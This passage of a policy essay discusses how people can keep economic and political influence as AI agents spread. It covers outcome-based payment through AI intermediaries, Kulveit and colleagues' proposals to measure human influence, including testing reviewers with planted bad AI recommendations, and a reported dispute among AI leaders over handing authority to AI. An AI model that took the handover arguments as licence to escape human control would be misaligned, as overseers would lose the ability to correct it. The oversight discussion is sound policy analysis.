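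A credential also shows only that a person exists. That person could sell it, or give it to their agent and never read what the agent posts. Secret ballots limit vote-selling because a buyer can't check how someone voted, but product reviews are public, so a buyer can easily check that they got the review they paid for. Proof of personhood stops one person from posing as thousands, but it doesn't ensure that credential holders have thought about what is posted in their names.

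### Paying suppliers by results

A satisfied customer may have overpaid or bought something that will soon break. Edelman and colleagues suggest AI-run intermediaries that would negotiate for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much those consumers benefit. The suppliers would bear the financial risk.

Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* uses car repair to explain the steps:

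1. The intermediary asks drivers what they want, such as a car that lasts or one that looks good.
2. It groups drivers with similar cars and needs.
3. Garages offer a low price if the repair fails and a higher one if it lasts.
4. The intermediary allocates the work according to these offers and the garages' records.
5. It provides finance or insurance while garages wait for the final payment.

Suppose a garage gets £350 if the car still runs well after six months and £150 if it doesn't, and the repair costs the garage £280. A garage whose repairs last 90 per cent of the time earns £330 on average and makes a profit. One whose repairs last half the time earns £250 on average and loses money, even if no driver complains or goes elsewhere.

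An intermediary with thousands of customers could also notice that some agents sell bikes too cheaply, which the owners in Project Deal could hardly have done. Airlines already buy some aircraft maintenance this way, but it is easy to check whether a plane can fly. Garages might refuse old cars or bribe drivers to report good results. A reader commenting on the institute's proposal pointed out that a gym can't control whether its members train properly.

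The intermediary might also serve someone else's ends. The institute wants intermediaries to be competing, audited nonprofits, but whoever decides how to measure a good social life or a useful assistant still has a lot of influence over what suppliers provide. The institute planned a trial for the summer of 2025 that would match 200 people with social events, and it was looking for testers that August. Edelman and his co-authors describe their general approach as still mostly theoretical.

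### Measuring and protecting human influence

None of these measures helps people who have no money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on revenue from AI to give people income and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI ownership of assets.

They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may become richer than those that do. Taxes that pay for household incomes would let people keep their influence over shops, but they also make people more dependent on the state, which might reduce their influence over the government.

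To find out whether people are losing influence, Kulveit and his co-authors would track AI's share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes. They would also watch whether laws become too complex for people to understand and whether voting still changes policy.

The figure for corporate decisions could be misleading, because a manager who spends 1.2 seconds approving an AI's choice would count as a human decision-maker. Testing whether human involvement changes the decisions would be more informative. Airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to check that screeners are paying attention. Companies could similarly insert bad recommendations among the AI's and report how many their reviewers reject.

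### The dispute of November 2026

People may also decide to give up some of this influence. Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (25 November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are shown to be safer than human drivers. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured turning over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI.

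Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman gave human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

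Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

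In public, then, both sides oppose letting AI govern. They say less about what happens when people delegate many separate tasks. If most households let an agent buy their groceries, for example, the companies that supply the agents gain a lot of influence over what farmers grow. Mills also quotes Amodei as saying there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. Neither side has said how to decide which cases those are.
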